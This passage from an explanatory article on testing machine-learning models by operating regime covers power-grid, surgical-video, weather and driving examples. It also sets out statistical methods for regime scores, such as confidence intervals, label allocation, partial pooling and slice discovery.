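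| | LUMINA | ML-OPF-Bench | GENCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Optimal power flow | Optimal power flow | Power flow with known generator settings |
| Source of stress | Higher total load, same collection as the training data | Heavier load and new operating limits | Line overloads after outages |
| Similar cases in training | Yes | No | Yes, but very few |
| Result | Error rises with load | Plain network's error rises from 0.3% to 87% | Error of 0.4% of the limit on slightly overloaded lines |

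These results are compatible. Engineers choose a thermal limit to keep a line from overheating, and the limit does not appear in the power-flow equations. The physics is the same at 99% and 101% of the limit, so a model that has learned to predict flows just below it can easily predict flows just above it.

GENCO did much worse on cases that were close to infeasible. On the 118-node network in *PF∆*, its mean power mismatch per node was 0.27 megavolt-amperes for the intact network, 0.45 for N-1 and 0.58 for N-2. For close-to-infeasible cases it was 22, about 80 times the figure for the intact network. In these cases, a small increase in demand can change the voltages a great deal, so the relationship the model has to learn becomes very steep. Making 10% of the training cases close to infeasible barely helped. Larger shares of difficult cases reduced the error on close-to-infeasible cases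 but increased it in the other regimes.

The best model in this regime also depends on the measure. On the close-to-infeasible cases, GENCO had a lower mean mismatch than its three neural competitors, but one of them, GNS-S, had a lower worst-case mismatch.

### Input quality

The quality of a model's input can worsen even when its surroundings stay the same. Reinke and colleagues examined this with seven algorithms that outline each surgical instrument separately, using the 2,231 annotated video frames described earlier. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

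Overall scores looked stable across the algorithms, but on the 260 frames in which instruments crossed, the median score was 0.34 lower than on all frames, and 0.52 lower for one algorithm. Smoke and motion caused smaller but clear drops. The largest drop therefore came from how the instruments were arranged, which a cleaner lens or better lighting would not change.

The comparison was between each group of frames and the full set, which includes that group. This makes the effect of a common condition look too small. Let w be the share of frames with the condition, and let M₁ and M₀ be the mean scores with and without it. The overall mean is wM₁ + (1 − w)M₀, so the difference between the group and the full set is

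M₁ − [wM₁ + (1 − w)M₀] = (1 − w)(M₁ − M₀)

Reflections appeared in 98% of the frames. If they lowered the mean score by 0.30, the mean for frames with reflections would be only about 0.006 below the overall mean. For blood, which appeared in 79% of the frames, the same drop would show up as 0.06. Reinke and colleagues used medians, for which this arithmetic is not exact, but comparison with the overall score still understates the effect of common conditions. This hardly affects the result for crossing instruments, which appeared in only 12% of the frames. Comparing frames with and without a condition avoids the problem, although only 41 frames had no reflections. It would still not separate conditions that tend to occur together, such as smoke and motion.

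### Place

In *SAFE*, Masi and Balestriero (2025) scored six AI weather models by location, using forecasts from throughout 2020 for up to ten days ahead on a 1.5° grid. The forecasts were for temperature about 1.5 kilometres above sea level and the pressure pattern at about 5.5 kilometres. The researchers grouped the grid points in four ways: by 231 countries and territories, 23 subregions, four national income levels, and land or water. They calculated the root mean squared error (RMSE) for each group, then measured unevenness by the gap in RMSE between the best and worst groups and by its variance across groups.

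Every model's accuracy differed between groups under every grouping, and the gaps grew quickly beyond three days ahead. Which groups had the largest errors also changed with the lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). At 12 hours, four of the six models did worst in low-income countries. At two days, errors rose with income level for all six, and this gap continued to grow. The models were generally better over land than over water at first, but by nine days ahead all except Pangu-Weather predicted temperature worse over land.

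Masi and Balestriero describe the income result as a bias against high-income countries, but geography probably explains much of it. Many rich countries lie in the middle latitudes and many poor ones in the tropics, and temperature and pressure vary much more from day to day in the middle latitudes. Once a forecast has lost much of its accuracy after several days, its errors will therefore be larger there, whichever model produced it. Researchers could test this explanation by calculating skill scores for each country relative to the long-term average for the date.

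The number and size of the groups matter too. More groups give more chances for an extreme score, and the gaps were larger for the groupings with more groups. Masi and Balestriero repeated the analysis without the outlying groups and found that the gaps grew similarly with lead time, so a few unusual places don't explain the growth. They counted a grid cell toward every country it touches, and a cell is nearly 170 kilometres wide at the equator, so a small country's score partly reflects its neighbours' weather.

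Comparing two models at the same places controls for most differences in difficulty. In *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025) compared two systems of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts this way, the machine-learning AIFS Single and the physics-based IFS Control. They calculated each system's RMSE for temperature 2 metres above the ground at every grid point over the summer of 2025, then counted the points where AIFS Single had the lower RMSE.

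They repeated the count for land, ground below 500 metres, areas with a GDP per person above roughly 8,100 international dollars, and points with more than 5% urban cover. Dividing the share of points where the AI system is better in each subset by the same share over the whole area shows whether its advantage is more or less widespread there. If it were better at 75% of all points but at 60% of urban points, the result would be 0.8.

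The AI system was better at more than half of the points in both hemispheres. Its advantage depended mainly on terrain height in the northern hemisphere, with better results over low ground, and on whether a point was on land or ocean in the southern hemisphere. The effects of wealth and urban cover were weaker and seemed to follow from performance over land in general. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suspect that results are better over low ground because it has more weather stations, and they plan to test this. Their measure only counts the points where a system is better, so an improvement of 0.01°C counts as much as one of 1°C.

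The AI system received terrain height and the land–sea boundary during training, but no information about wealth or cities. Its performance still differed by wealth and between cities and other areas, because wealth and cities are correlated with information it did receive. A tester therefore can't assume that a model performs equally well across a category just because that category wasn't an input.

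### Operational design domains

Developers of automated vehicles have to state the conditions in which their systems are meant to work, which they call the operational design domain. The engineering association SAE International defines the term in J3016, its standard on driving automation. The definition includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as features of the road and traffic. For example, the domain of a motorway system might be divided roads, speeds up to 100 kilometres per hour, day or night, dry weather or light rain, and no roadworks.

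Aviation has long had something similar. An aircraft's flight manual lists limits on speed, weight and altitude, and the kinds of flight the authorities have approved the aircraft for, such as flight at night, by instruments alone or in icing conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has adopted the term operational design domain in its guidance on machine learning.

A tester can derive a set of regimes from a domain of this kind before anyone has collected data. For the motorway system, light and weather give four regimes: dry days, dry nights, rainy days and rainy nights. The tester can then see if the test set contains no rainy nights, a gap that someone who derived the regimes from the test data alone could easily overlook.

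The boundary of the domain needs testing as well. "Light rain" is little use as a limit until someone defines it in millimetres per hour and checks that the vehicle's sensors can measure it. Recognizing that conditions have left the domain is itself a prediction, and it can be wrong in two ways. The system can raise a false alarm, or it can miss the change and keep driving in conditions it was not designed for.

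The same idea would suit models of power grids. A domain for the plain neural network in ML-OPF-Bench could specify the 118-node network and the range of demand and operating limits in its training data. The scenario with new limits would lie outside this domain, so an operator would know to use a conventional solver there, even if the neural network had scored well before.

An operational design domain, like schema completion, covers only the conditions that its writers thought of. A developer can also raise the overall score by removing difficult conditions from the domain, which is legitimate only if the system is not used in those conditions.

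### Rules for a good division

Testers should fix the regimes before they look at the errors. Otherwise they can keep moving a boundary until a difference appears or disappears, and some differences will be due to chance. Reinke and colleagues ranked ten algorithms from a surgical imaging competition by their near-worst scores, the 5th percentile, under six ways of grouping the frames by video and by phase of the operation. Compared with the original frame-by-frame ranking, the winner changed in 80% of the alternatives. A developer who could choose the grouping after seeing the results might choose one in which their own algorithm won.

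This rule still allows learning from errors, as the radiologist did with the chest drains. A pattern found that way is a hypothesis, and the way to test it is to define the new regime in writing and score the model on fresh cases.

The user should also be able to identify the regime when the model makes its prediction. An operator can switch to a slower but exact solver when a line is out, because the outage is known at once. The HRRR study groups its results by measured sunlight and the GENCO study by true line loadings, which become known only later. Such groups can help a developer diagnose a fault, but a user can't rely on them to decide when to distrust a forecast.

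A tester can often replace such a variable with one that is available in time, such as forecast sunlight instead of measured sunlight. Some cases will then fall in the wrong group, which reduces the difference between the groups. Suppose that 70% of the days with a forecast of little sunlight turn out dull and 30% sunny. With the temperature biases from the HRRR study, the average bias on those days would be 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2.5, or about 1.4°C, less than half of the 3°C found on days that were actually dull. A forecaster who wants to correct tomorrow's forecast needs the smaller figure.

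A regime should differ from its neighbours in how the system works or in how much harm an error does. Close-to-infeasible cases differ in the first way, because voltages respond much more strongly to demand. Overloaded lines differ in the second, because an operator who misses an overload may let a line overheat. When the mechanism differs, poor results in a regime can also suggest a remedy. For example, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues named finer spatial resolution as a priority because the AI weather system was weak over high ground. Regimes drawn by national income are harder to justify by mechanism, because income partly stands in for latitude. Reporting results by income may still be useful, since people in poor countries often have less protection from the weather.

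If the relevant variable is continuous, the tester may not need a boundary. Plotting error against load, as Li and colleagues did, shows where the error starts to rise, whereas a single category for heavy load would mix moderate and extreme cases. If a decision requires a boundary, a physical rating or an operating rule is a better basis for it than a round number.

Finally, the regimes have to be few enough for each to contain a useful number of cases, because a score from a handful of cases is very uncertain. In the surgical data, only 119 frames were largely free of artefacts, and they came from at most ten operations. When an important regime has too few cases, the tester can collect or simulate more, or merge the regime with a similar one. If none of these is possible, reporting the regime as untested is better than leaving it out.

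### Combined conditions

Conditions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together, and scoring each condition separately may hide the danger. Suppose a driving system has the following invented results on 10,000 scenes.

| Conditions | Scenes | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 8,000 | 160 | 2% |
| Dry night | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| Rainy day | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| Rainy night | 200 | 60 | 30% |

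The system handles darkness alone or rain alone almost as well as a dry day, and fails only when they coincide. But if the tester scores night and rain separately, each has an error rate of 7.9% (87 of 1,100), and the system appears to have moderate trouble with each.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With four kinds of weather and three kinds each of road, light and traffic, there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of conditions, which here takes only 12 well-chosen scenes. One scene per pair can reveal a failure that always happens under that pair, but it isn't enough to estimate an error rate. To estimate one, testers can score all the cases in a larger test set that share a pair of conditions, such as rain at night, whatever the road and traffic.

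Any number of components in a power grid can fail at once, so test cases can be grouped by the number of outages. Puech and colleagues trained the model GENCO on cases with up to two outages and tested it on 9,000 cases for each number of outages from 1 to 20. They compared it with the linear approximation that engineers use when the full calculation takes too long. GENCO's errors grew gradually with the number of outages. Its median error, relative to the power at each node, was 2.85 times smaller than the approximation's for one outage and 1.5 times smaller for 20.

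The researchers chose the failed components at random across the grid and left out cases in which the outages split the grid into separate parts. Real multiple outages often cluster, for example along a storm's path, and can split a grid. The gradual decline therefore shows that the model works for scattered failures, but a storm could be considerably harder for it.

### Transitions between regimes

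Testing by regime usually assigns each case to one state, but a system takes time to move between states. Power-flow calculations leave out this transition because they describe a grid that has settled. Even a test with thousands of N-1 power-flow cases therefore doesn't cover the first seconds after a line fails.

Data recorded over time include cases from the transition between regimes, but the regime average can hide the errors on those cases. For example, a model that predicts demand from the previous six hours of data still receives some input from the intact network during the first six hours of an outage. If a typical outage lasts 120 hours, these hours make up 5% of the outage regime. With an error rate of 40% in the first six hours and 4% afterwards, the regime average is only 5.8%. The tester can find the high initial error rate by treating the first six hours as a separate regime.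 The length of that window should be based on something known beforehand, in this case the length of the model's input.

Weather patterns are harder to handle, because nobody knows in advance when one will change to another. There are 12 possible changes among the four Euro-Atlantic patterns described earlier. A tester can sort past forecasts by these changes to learn which ones the model handles badly. But a forecaster knows only the current pattern and the one the model predicts, so a warning for users has to rely on those two.

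Trained observers of surgical video often disagree about when one phase of an operation ends and the next begins, so some apparent errors near a transition may only reflect this disagreement. Allowing a few seconds' tolerance solves part of the problem but discards information about the size of the errors. In a related task reported by Reinke and colleagues, models had to find the time of an event in a video, and an answer within five seconds counted as correct. The best model on short segments was right 43% of the time, and the best on whole operations was right 28% of the time. Because an answer six seconds off counted the same as one several minutes off, the researchers also reported how large the timing errors were.

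## How far can the figure for a single regime be trusted?

A score for one regime is often based on few test cases, and the tester's choice of cases can distort the score. Even an accurate score doesn't show why the model does worse in one regime than in another.

### Sampling error

In the grid example, model A was wrong in 40 of 100 outage hours. Another 100 outage hours would probably give a somewhat different count. Testers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. If the 100 hours are independent, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is about 31% to 50% for model A and about 6% to 17% for model B, which made 10 errors.

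The test therefore leaves both rates uncertain, but it clearly shows that B is better during outages. It doesn't show which model is better under heavy load, where A made 20 errors in 400 hours and B made 16. Even if A was also wrong in all 16 hours when B was wrong, the models differ in only four hours. If they were equally good, all four would favour the same model one time in eight.

The textbook 95% interval for an error rate p measured on n cases is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). For A's 40 errors it nearly matches Wilson's interval, but with no errors its width is zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the textbook interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's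 interval or a simple Bayesian one. The "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval is also safe, but usually wider than necessary.

A regime without any errors needs its own calculation. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

A model that makes no errors in 100 outage hours could still have a true error rate of up to 2.95%, at 95% confidence. When there are no errors in n cases, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the model makes one error, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 473 cases. If outages make up 1% of hours, 300 outage hours take about three and a half years to accumulate.

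### Consecutive hours of one outage

These calculations assume that each case gives new information. Suppose instead that the 100 outage hours came from five outages of 20 hours each. The same line is out throughout an outage and demand changes slowly, so a model that is wrong in one hour will often be wrong in the next. In the extreme case, A is wrong throughout two outages and right throughout the other three. Its 40 errors in 100 hours then amount to two failures in five trials, and the Wilson interval widens to between 12% and 77%.

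The dependence is usually weaker. With m hours per outage and a correlation of ρ between the errors in any two hours of the same outage, n hours are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent hours. If m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, 100 hours are equivalent to about 15, and the interval for A runs from about 20% to 64%. Ten hours from each of ten outages would be equivalent to about 27, so it is better to sample more outages than more hours from the same ones.

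Testers can also estimate the effect from the errors themselves. The clustered standard error takes the usual squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of cases in the same cluster, here the same outage:

SE² = p(1 − p)/n + (1/n²) Σ (yᵢ − p)(yⱼ − p)

Here y is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different hours within an outage. When errors tend to occur together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In the extreme case above, it grows from 4.9 to 21.9 percentage points, which is exactly the standard error for five independent cases.

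This correction needs a fair number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated exams with several questions about each passage of text, and its intervals were still too narrow when the exam was small. Only a Bayesian model that gave each passage its own success rate had the right coverage at every exam size.

The zero-error result is even weaker evidence when the hours within an outage are not independent. If the model's predictions for an outage are either all right or all wrong, five outages without an error are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

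### Dividing a labelling budget

The tester needs the correct answer, or label, for each case to score it, and getting one may take an expert or a slow exact calculation. A tester who can pay for 1,000 labels has to decide how many to get for each regime. Sampling in proportion to the regime weights would yield only ten labels for outages.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the best division for estimating the overall average in 1934. The number of cases in regime k should be proportional to its weight wₖ times the standard deviation σₖ of the errors within it:

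nₖ = n × wₖσₖ / Σⱼ wⱼσⱼ

A regime needs more cases if it is large, because its errors count for more in the average, or if its errors vary widely, because each case is then weaker evidence of the regime's mean. For an error that is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation in regime k is σₖ = √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)), where pₖ is the error rate. Model A's standard deviations are about 0.099 in normal hours, 0.218 under heavy load and 0.490 in outages. Multiplying these by the regimes' weights of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 gives 0.0945, 0.0087 and 0.0049, so Neyman's formula assigns 874, 81 and 45 labels.

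The table compares this division with others, assuming that the hours are independent and that the archive has enough outages to choose from. The margins are approximate half-widths of 95% intervals, in percentage points.

| Division | Normal | Heavy load | Outage | Margin, overall error | Margin, outage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 950 | 40 | 10 | ±0.73 | ±30 |
| Neyman | 874 | 81 | 45 | ±0.67 | ±14 |
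| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | ±1.02 | ±5 |
| 200 outage hours, Neyman for the rest | 732 | 68 | 200 | ±0.72 | ±7 |

Neyman's division gives the most precise overall figure but tests few outage hours, because outages contribute so little to the average. Equal division tests outages well but makes the overall figure less precise. The fixed quota of 200 outage hours in the last row is a better compromise, because it reduces overall precision by only 0.05 points compared with Neyman's division and halves the margin of error for outages.

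The plain average is distorted unless the test set contains each regime in proportion to its share of real use. With equal numbers from each regime, A's average error would be (1% + 5% + 40%)/3, or 15.3%. Weighting the regimes by their shares of real use restores the 1.55%, and the same regime scores can be reweighted for any other mix of hours without new labels. The weights are also uncertain, however. If outages make up 2% of hours instead of 1%, with heavy load unchanged, A's overall error is 1.94%.

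Neyman's formula requires the standard deviation in each regime, which is unknown before labelling. Estimating it from a few labelled cases per regime can fail when errors are rare. A model with a 1% error rate has a 90% chance of making no errors in ten normal hours. The estimated standard deviation for the normal regime is then zero, so the formula assigns it no more labels, even though it makes up 95% of all hours.

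Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) measured how much damage this does in *TS-Neyman* by simulating a model with error rates from 2% to 35% in five groups, the hardest of which held 1% of the cases. They compared the squared error of each method's overall estimate with the squared error Neyman's formula achieves when the standard deviations are known. Dividing the labels equally among the groups produced 1.36 to 1.49 times that error, depending on the budget. Using standard deviations from a small pilot produced 4 to 38 times that error, and updating them after every label was even worse, at up to 79 times.

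Their own method also updates after every label, but it accounts for uncertainty in the standard deviations. For each group, it draws a plausible standard deviation at random from a range that is wide while the group has few labels. It then selects a case to label from the group where one more label would most reduce the variance of the overall estimate, a reduction proportional to wₖ²σₖ²/[nₖ(nₖ + 1)]. A group with no errors so far therefore still gets an occasional label. The method stayed within about 15% of the ideal. However, Morikawa and colleagues warn that it can give too few labels to small groups that matter for safety, and they advise testers to set minimum quotas.

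The gain from Neyman's formula may also be small. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found almost no advantage over proportional sampling on an image collection whose groups were about equally variable. On another collection, poor estimates led the formula to assign too few labels to a highly variable group.

### Regimes missing from the test set

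No way of dividing the labels helps with a regime that the tester never sampled. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Averages*, derive the resulting bias. If regime k makes up a share ŵₖ of the test set and wₖ of real use, and the model's mean score there is μₖ, the plain average is off by

Σₖ (ŵₖ − wₖ)μₖ

More test cases reduce the sampling error but not this bias, which depends only on the mix of cases. If the grid test had contained only normal and heavy-load hours, A's error rate would have been 1.16% instead of 1.55%, and B's 2.08% instead of 2.16%. Leaving out the outages lowers A's error rate more because A is worse in outages. If the tester knows that outages make up 1% of hours but has no outage cases, the test can establish only that A's overall error is between 1.15% and 2.15%, apart from sampling error.

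Klearman and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied systems that search a document collection and pass what they find to a language model. They used a language model to extract the main concepts from each document, grouped these concepts into topics, and checked which topics the test questions covered. In NFCorpus, a medical collection with 323 test questions, the questions covered only about half of the 326 topics. Twenty-six topics held 17.3% of the documents but received 1.1% of the questions. The topic of immune cells, for example, had 122 documents and one question. Search quality tended to be worse in the less-tested topics, so the published average probably overstates how well the systems search.

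The size of the overstatement depends on what people ask. A topic's share of the documents can differ from its share of users' questions. Klearman and colleagues acknowledge that the real mix of questions is often unknown, so they suggest reporting scores by topic. Topic also explains only a small part of the variation in scores on NFCorpus. For one search method, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.31 overall and 0.29 within topics.

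Their comparison of two commercial embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching, shows how much the weights can matter. In 1,000 resamples of the test questions, OpenAI's model had the higher average 32.2% of the time when every question counted equally, but 63.3% of the time when every topic did. Neither result is lopsided enough to show that one model is better. But a buyer who looked only at the usual average, which counts every question equally, would have leaned toward the other model without knowing that the choice depended on the mix of questions.

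### The worst of many scores

A tester who scores many regimes naturally looks at the worst one, but its measured error rate is usually higher than its true rate. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% in each of 20 regimes, and the tester scores 100 independent cases from each. By chance alone, the worst regime will have a measured error rate of about 16% on average, and the best about 5%.

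*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined the usual summaries of such differences, including the gap between the best and worst group, the largest deviation from the mean, and the variance across groups. All of them are too high on average, because noise spreads the scores apart. In simulations with 5,000 people, the overestimate grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. The gap across 40 languages could therefore look larger than the gap across 15 age groups, even if the true differences are the same.

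For the variance, the excess has a simple form. If Yₖ is the measured score in group k, μₖ the true score and sₖ the standard error of Yₖ, then with K groups

expected variance of the Yₖ = variance of the μₖ + (1/K) Σₖ sₖ²

The tester can subtract an estimate of the last term. In the example with 20 regimes, the scores differ only because of noise, with a standard error of 3 points in every regime. Their expected variance is therefore 9 squared points, and the corrected figure is zero on average.

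An interval around the corrected figure needs a further correction. Testers often use the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the test cases and recalculates the figure each time. Each draw adds noise about as large as the noise already in the test data. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy, the bootstrap intervals for the variance never included the correct value of zero, even after they subtracted the original noise. When they subtracted both sources of noise, more than 99% of the intervals included zero.

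The correction changed the conclusion on real data too. A model predicted from U.S. census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and was scored on how often it recognized the people who did. The uncorrected figures showed clear differences between age groups and between racial groups. With the correction, the data were compatible with no difference. The smallest age group held only 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

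If the worst regime matters, the simplest check is to score the model again on fresh cases from that regime. This removes the exaggeration, because the tester did not use the new cases to choose the regime. The exaggeration is much greater when a program searches thousands of slices for bad scores.

### Partial pooling

The tester can also improve the regime scores themselves through partial pooling, which estimates each regime's score as a value between its own score and the overall average. The regime's own score is right on average but noisy, while the overall average is stable but wrong wherever the regimes differ. The evidence determines how close the estimate is to each.

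Hierarchical models do this by treating the true regime scores as draws from a common distribution. In its simplest form, the estimate for regime k is

M + [τ²/(τ² + sₖ²)] × (Yₖ − M)

where M is the average over regimes, τ is the standard deviation of the true scores, which the tester estimates from the data, and sₖ is again the standard error. Suppose M is 10%, τ is 3 points, and a regime has a measured error rate of 16%. With 100 cases, its standard error is also 3 points, so the estimate moves halfway to the average, to 13%. With 900 cases it stays at 15.4%. With 25 it drops to 11.2%.

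Structured regression also uses what the regimes have in common. A tester might model the error rate on rainy nights as a baseline plus an effect of rain, an effect of darkness and an extra effect of the two combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* fits effects like these with a penalty on their size, so an effect stays at zero unless the data support it strongly enough. The method returns each regime's own score if there is no penalty, and the same average for every regime if the penalty is very large.

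The paper tests this on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers treated about 74,000 admissions as the whole population, repeatedly drew test sets of 5,000, and used them to estimate the true scores of 32 groups defined by race, age and sex. Almost half of these groups had fewer than 25 patients in the test set. Structured regression and two simpler forms of partial pooling were all much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression also gave confidence intervals that were up to 20% narrower and still had the right coverage.

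This accuracy is an average over groups, and pooling can make the estimate worse for a regime that really is different. Suppose that with the same M and τ as above, the model makes 10 errors in 25 outage cases. The formula lowers the estimated error rate from 40% to 16%, as if most of the excess were noise. Yet if the true rate were 16%, 10 or more errors in 25 cases would occur less than 1% of the time. The outage regime does not belong in the same distribution as the others, and pooling has hidden the failure the test was meant to find. The same can happen with the rainy nights in the earlier driving example. With 200 scenes, the evidence for an extra effect is overwhelming, but with five scenes and two errors, the penalty might leave the estimate near the 4% predicted from the separate effects of rain and darkness.

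*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found this on a larger scale in simulated school test results for student groups in different states. When the states really differed, a method that pooled all of them pulled many estimates too far toward the overall mean, and some of its 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. With a method that borrowed mainly from similar states, the intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. For dangerous regimes, testers should therefore report the raw counts next to the pooled estimate, and should not pool outages with intact hours just because outages are scarce.

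Regimes can differ even when a test finds no clear difference between them. In the hospital data, a statistical test found no differences between groups in the share of returning patients that the model missed. But the intervals were so wide that the researchers called the result inconclusive, not evidence of equal performance.

### Gaps that are not defects

A real gap between two regimes may only mean that one is harder to predict, as with summer rain in Canada. A gap can also arise when the model makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both. For example, a model might miss 20% of overloads and raise a false alarm in 1% of safe hours, both in normal operation and in outages. If overloads occur in 2% of normal hours and 30% of outage hours, its error rate is 1.4% in normal operation and 6.7% in outages, almost five times as high. But its alarms are correct 97% of the time in outages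 and only 62% of the time in normal operation, so by that measure it does better in outages. Both differences come entirely from the base rate, the share of hours with an overload.

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out which gaps to expect between groups of people, but the argument also applies to regimes. In each of their four basic situations, one thing differs between groups while another stays the same.

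| Situation | What differs | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The outcome for given inputs | More lines run near their limits, but equal loads have equal effects |
| Outcome shift | The outcome for given inputs | The mix of inputs | Line limits are lower in hot weather, and the model has no temperature data |
| Label shift | How often the event occurs | The inputs for a given outcome | A disease is more common in one clinic but looks the same on scans |
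| Presentation shift | The inputs for a given outcome | How often the event occurs | A disease is equally common but harder to see on scans of patients lying down |

In all four, the best possible model may score differently between groups, and one that knows the regime may also need different miss rates. If overloads are more common during outages, a good model gives higher risk scores when a line is out. At a fixed alarm threshold, it will then tend to miss fewer overloads during outages but raise more false alarms. Forcing these rates to be equal would make its predictions worse. But the best possible model that knows the regime is still calibrated in each one, so poor calibration within a regime is stronger evidence of a defect than a high error rate.

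### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation to see how much of a gap comes from differences between the cases. The tester chooses a control variable, reweights the whole test set to match that variable's distribution in the regime, and compares the weighted score with the regime's score.

Suppose model A's error rate is 12% in the 500 "close" hours, when some line was already close to its limit an hour earlier, and 1% in the other 9,500, which gives the overall rate of 1.55%. Of the 100 outage hours, 60 were close hours. The tester gives each close hour in the test set a weight of 60/500 and each of the others 40/9,500, so that close hours make up 60% of the total weight, as they do of the outage hours. The weighted error rate is 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 1%, or 7.6%. Closeness to the limits therefore explains about 6 of the 38 points between A's overall error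 rate and its 40% in outages, and the other 32 must have another cause.

The choice of control variable determines what the comparison tests. If the tester controls for all the model's inputs and the gap disappears, the result is consistent with covariate shift. Controlling for the model's own risk score tests whether equal scores mean equal risks in every regime. The control variable must not reveal the regime, though. If it includes the status of each line, only outage hours get weight, and the comparison shows no gap however bad the model is.

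Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on two prediction tasks with U.S. census data, grouped by race and ethnicity. Differences in the inputs explained much of the gap in performance between groups when the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000, but less of it when the task was to predict who had public health insurance. On the insurance task, telling the model each person's group improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other inputs were related to insurance coverage differently in different groups.

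They recommend using controlled evaluation alongside ordinary scores by group, choosing the control variables from knowledge of how the data arise, and stating the causal assumptions openly. They also point out a serious limitation, which is that the controls can explain the whole gap between groups even when the model is useless. For example, a model that never predicts an overload is wrong in every overload hour, but if overloads depend only on how close the lines are to their limits, controlling for that closeness explains the whole gap between regimes.

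A second model can help where this method fails. Over the same outage hours, A was wrong 40 times and B only 10, so at least 30 of A's errors were avoidable. The operator has to deal with a 40% error rate in outages whatever its cause, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy, such as adding temperature data, training on more outages, or switching to an exact solver.

### Selective labels

These comparisons assume that the labelled cases represent their regime, but people's decisions often determine which cases get labelled. A hospital may scan only the patients whom a doctor already suspects of having the disease, and a grid company may keep detailed records mainly of hours in which something went wrong.

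Suppose a company keeps records of every hour with an overload and every safe hour during outages, but only a tenth of the safe hours in normal operation. A model correctly forecasts a 10% risk for each of 100 normal hours, and ten of them have an overload. The archive contains those ten hours but only nine of the 90 safe ones. The overload rate in the archive is therefore 53%, and the model seems to have badly underestimated the risk. For outage hours with the same forecast, the rate in the archive is the correct 10%. The tester would see a large difference in calibration between the regimes, caused entirely by the record-keeping.

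Pfohl and colleagues show that the effect of selection on calibration depends on how the data were selected. If selection depends only on the inputs or the regime, the best possible model that uses both stays calibrated in every regime. Selection that depends only on the outcome distorts calibration equally in all regimes. If selection depends on the outcome and also on the regime or the inputs, as in this archive, it can by itself make calibration differ between regimes.

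If the company knows that it kept one in ten safe hours, the tester can count each of those hours ten times and recover the correct rate. Otherwise, the tester cannot detect the distortion from the archive alone. For a power grid, the tester can avoid the problem by drawing hours at random within each regime, whether or not anyone thought them worth recording, and running the exact calculation on all of them. This is harder in medicine, because it may mean scanning patients who seem healthy.

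## Can failing regimes be found when nobody has named them?

Scoring by regime can miss a condition that nobody has listed, as the chest-drain study showed. A program can look for such conditions by searching the test cases for groups in which a model makes unusually many errors, a method called slice discovery. These searches have found real failures, but they also return groups whose high error rates are due to chance, so the tester has to check each result.

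### Searching recorded attributes

Many test sets list attributes for each case, such as the weather, the type of road and the time of day. A slice is a combination of attribute values, for example rain at night. If there are 20 yes/no attributes and a slice can require, exclude or ignore each one, there are 3²⁰ possible slices, or about 3.5 billion.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, showed how to find the worst combinations without scoring them all. Their score rewards a high error rate and penalizes small size. For a slice S containing |S| of the n test cases, with mean error e_S in the slice and e overall, it is

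score = α(e_S/e − 1) − (1 − α)(n/|S| − 1)

The weight α, at most 1, sets the balance between the two parts. The whole test set always scores zero, and the program returns the K slices with the highest positive scores. With α = 0.95, the driving example from the discussion of combined conditions gives these results:

| Slice | Scenes | Errors | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 10,000 | 274 | 2.7% | 0 |
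| Night | 1,100 | 87 | 7.9% | 1.4 |
| Rain | 1,100 | 87 | 7.9% | 1.4 |
| Rain at night | 200 | 60 | 30% | 7.0 |

The search ranks rainy nights first.

The paper's pseudocode sets α to 0.5 by default, but no slice can then score above zero. The ratio e_S/e equals the slice's share of all errors multiplied by n/|S|, so it can never exceed n/|S|, and the penalty for small size always cancels or outweighs it. With α = 0.95, a slice still needs more than 5.3% of all errors to get a positive score. By default, it must also contain at least 32 cases or 1% of the test set, whichever is larger. In the driving example that is 100 scenes, so the search would overlook a combination with 99 scenes even if the system failed in every one. A tester looking for rare dangerous conditions can lower the minimum size and raise α, but will then get more findings that are due to chance.

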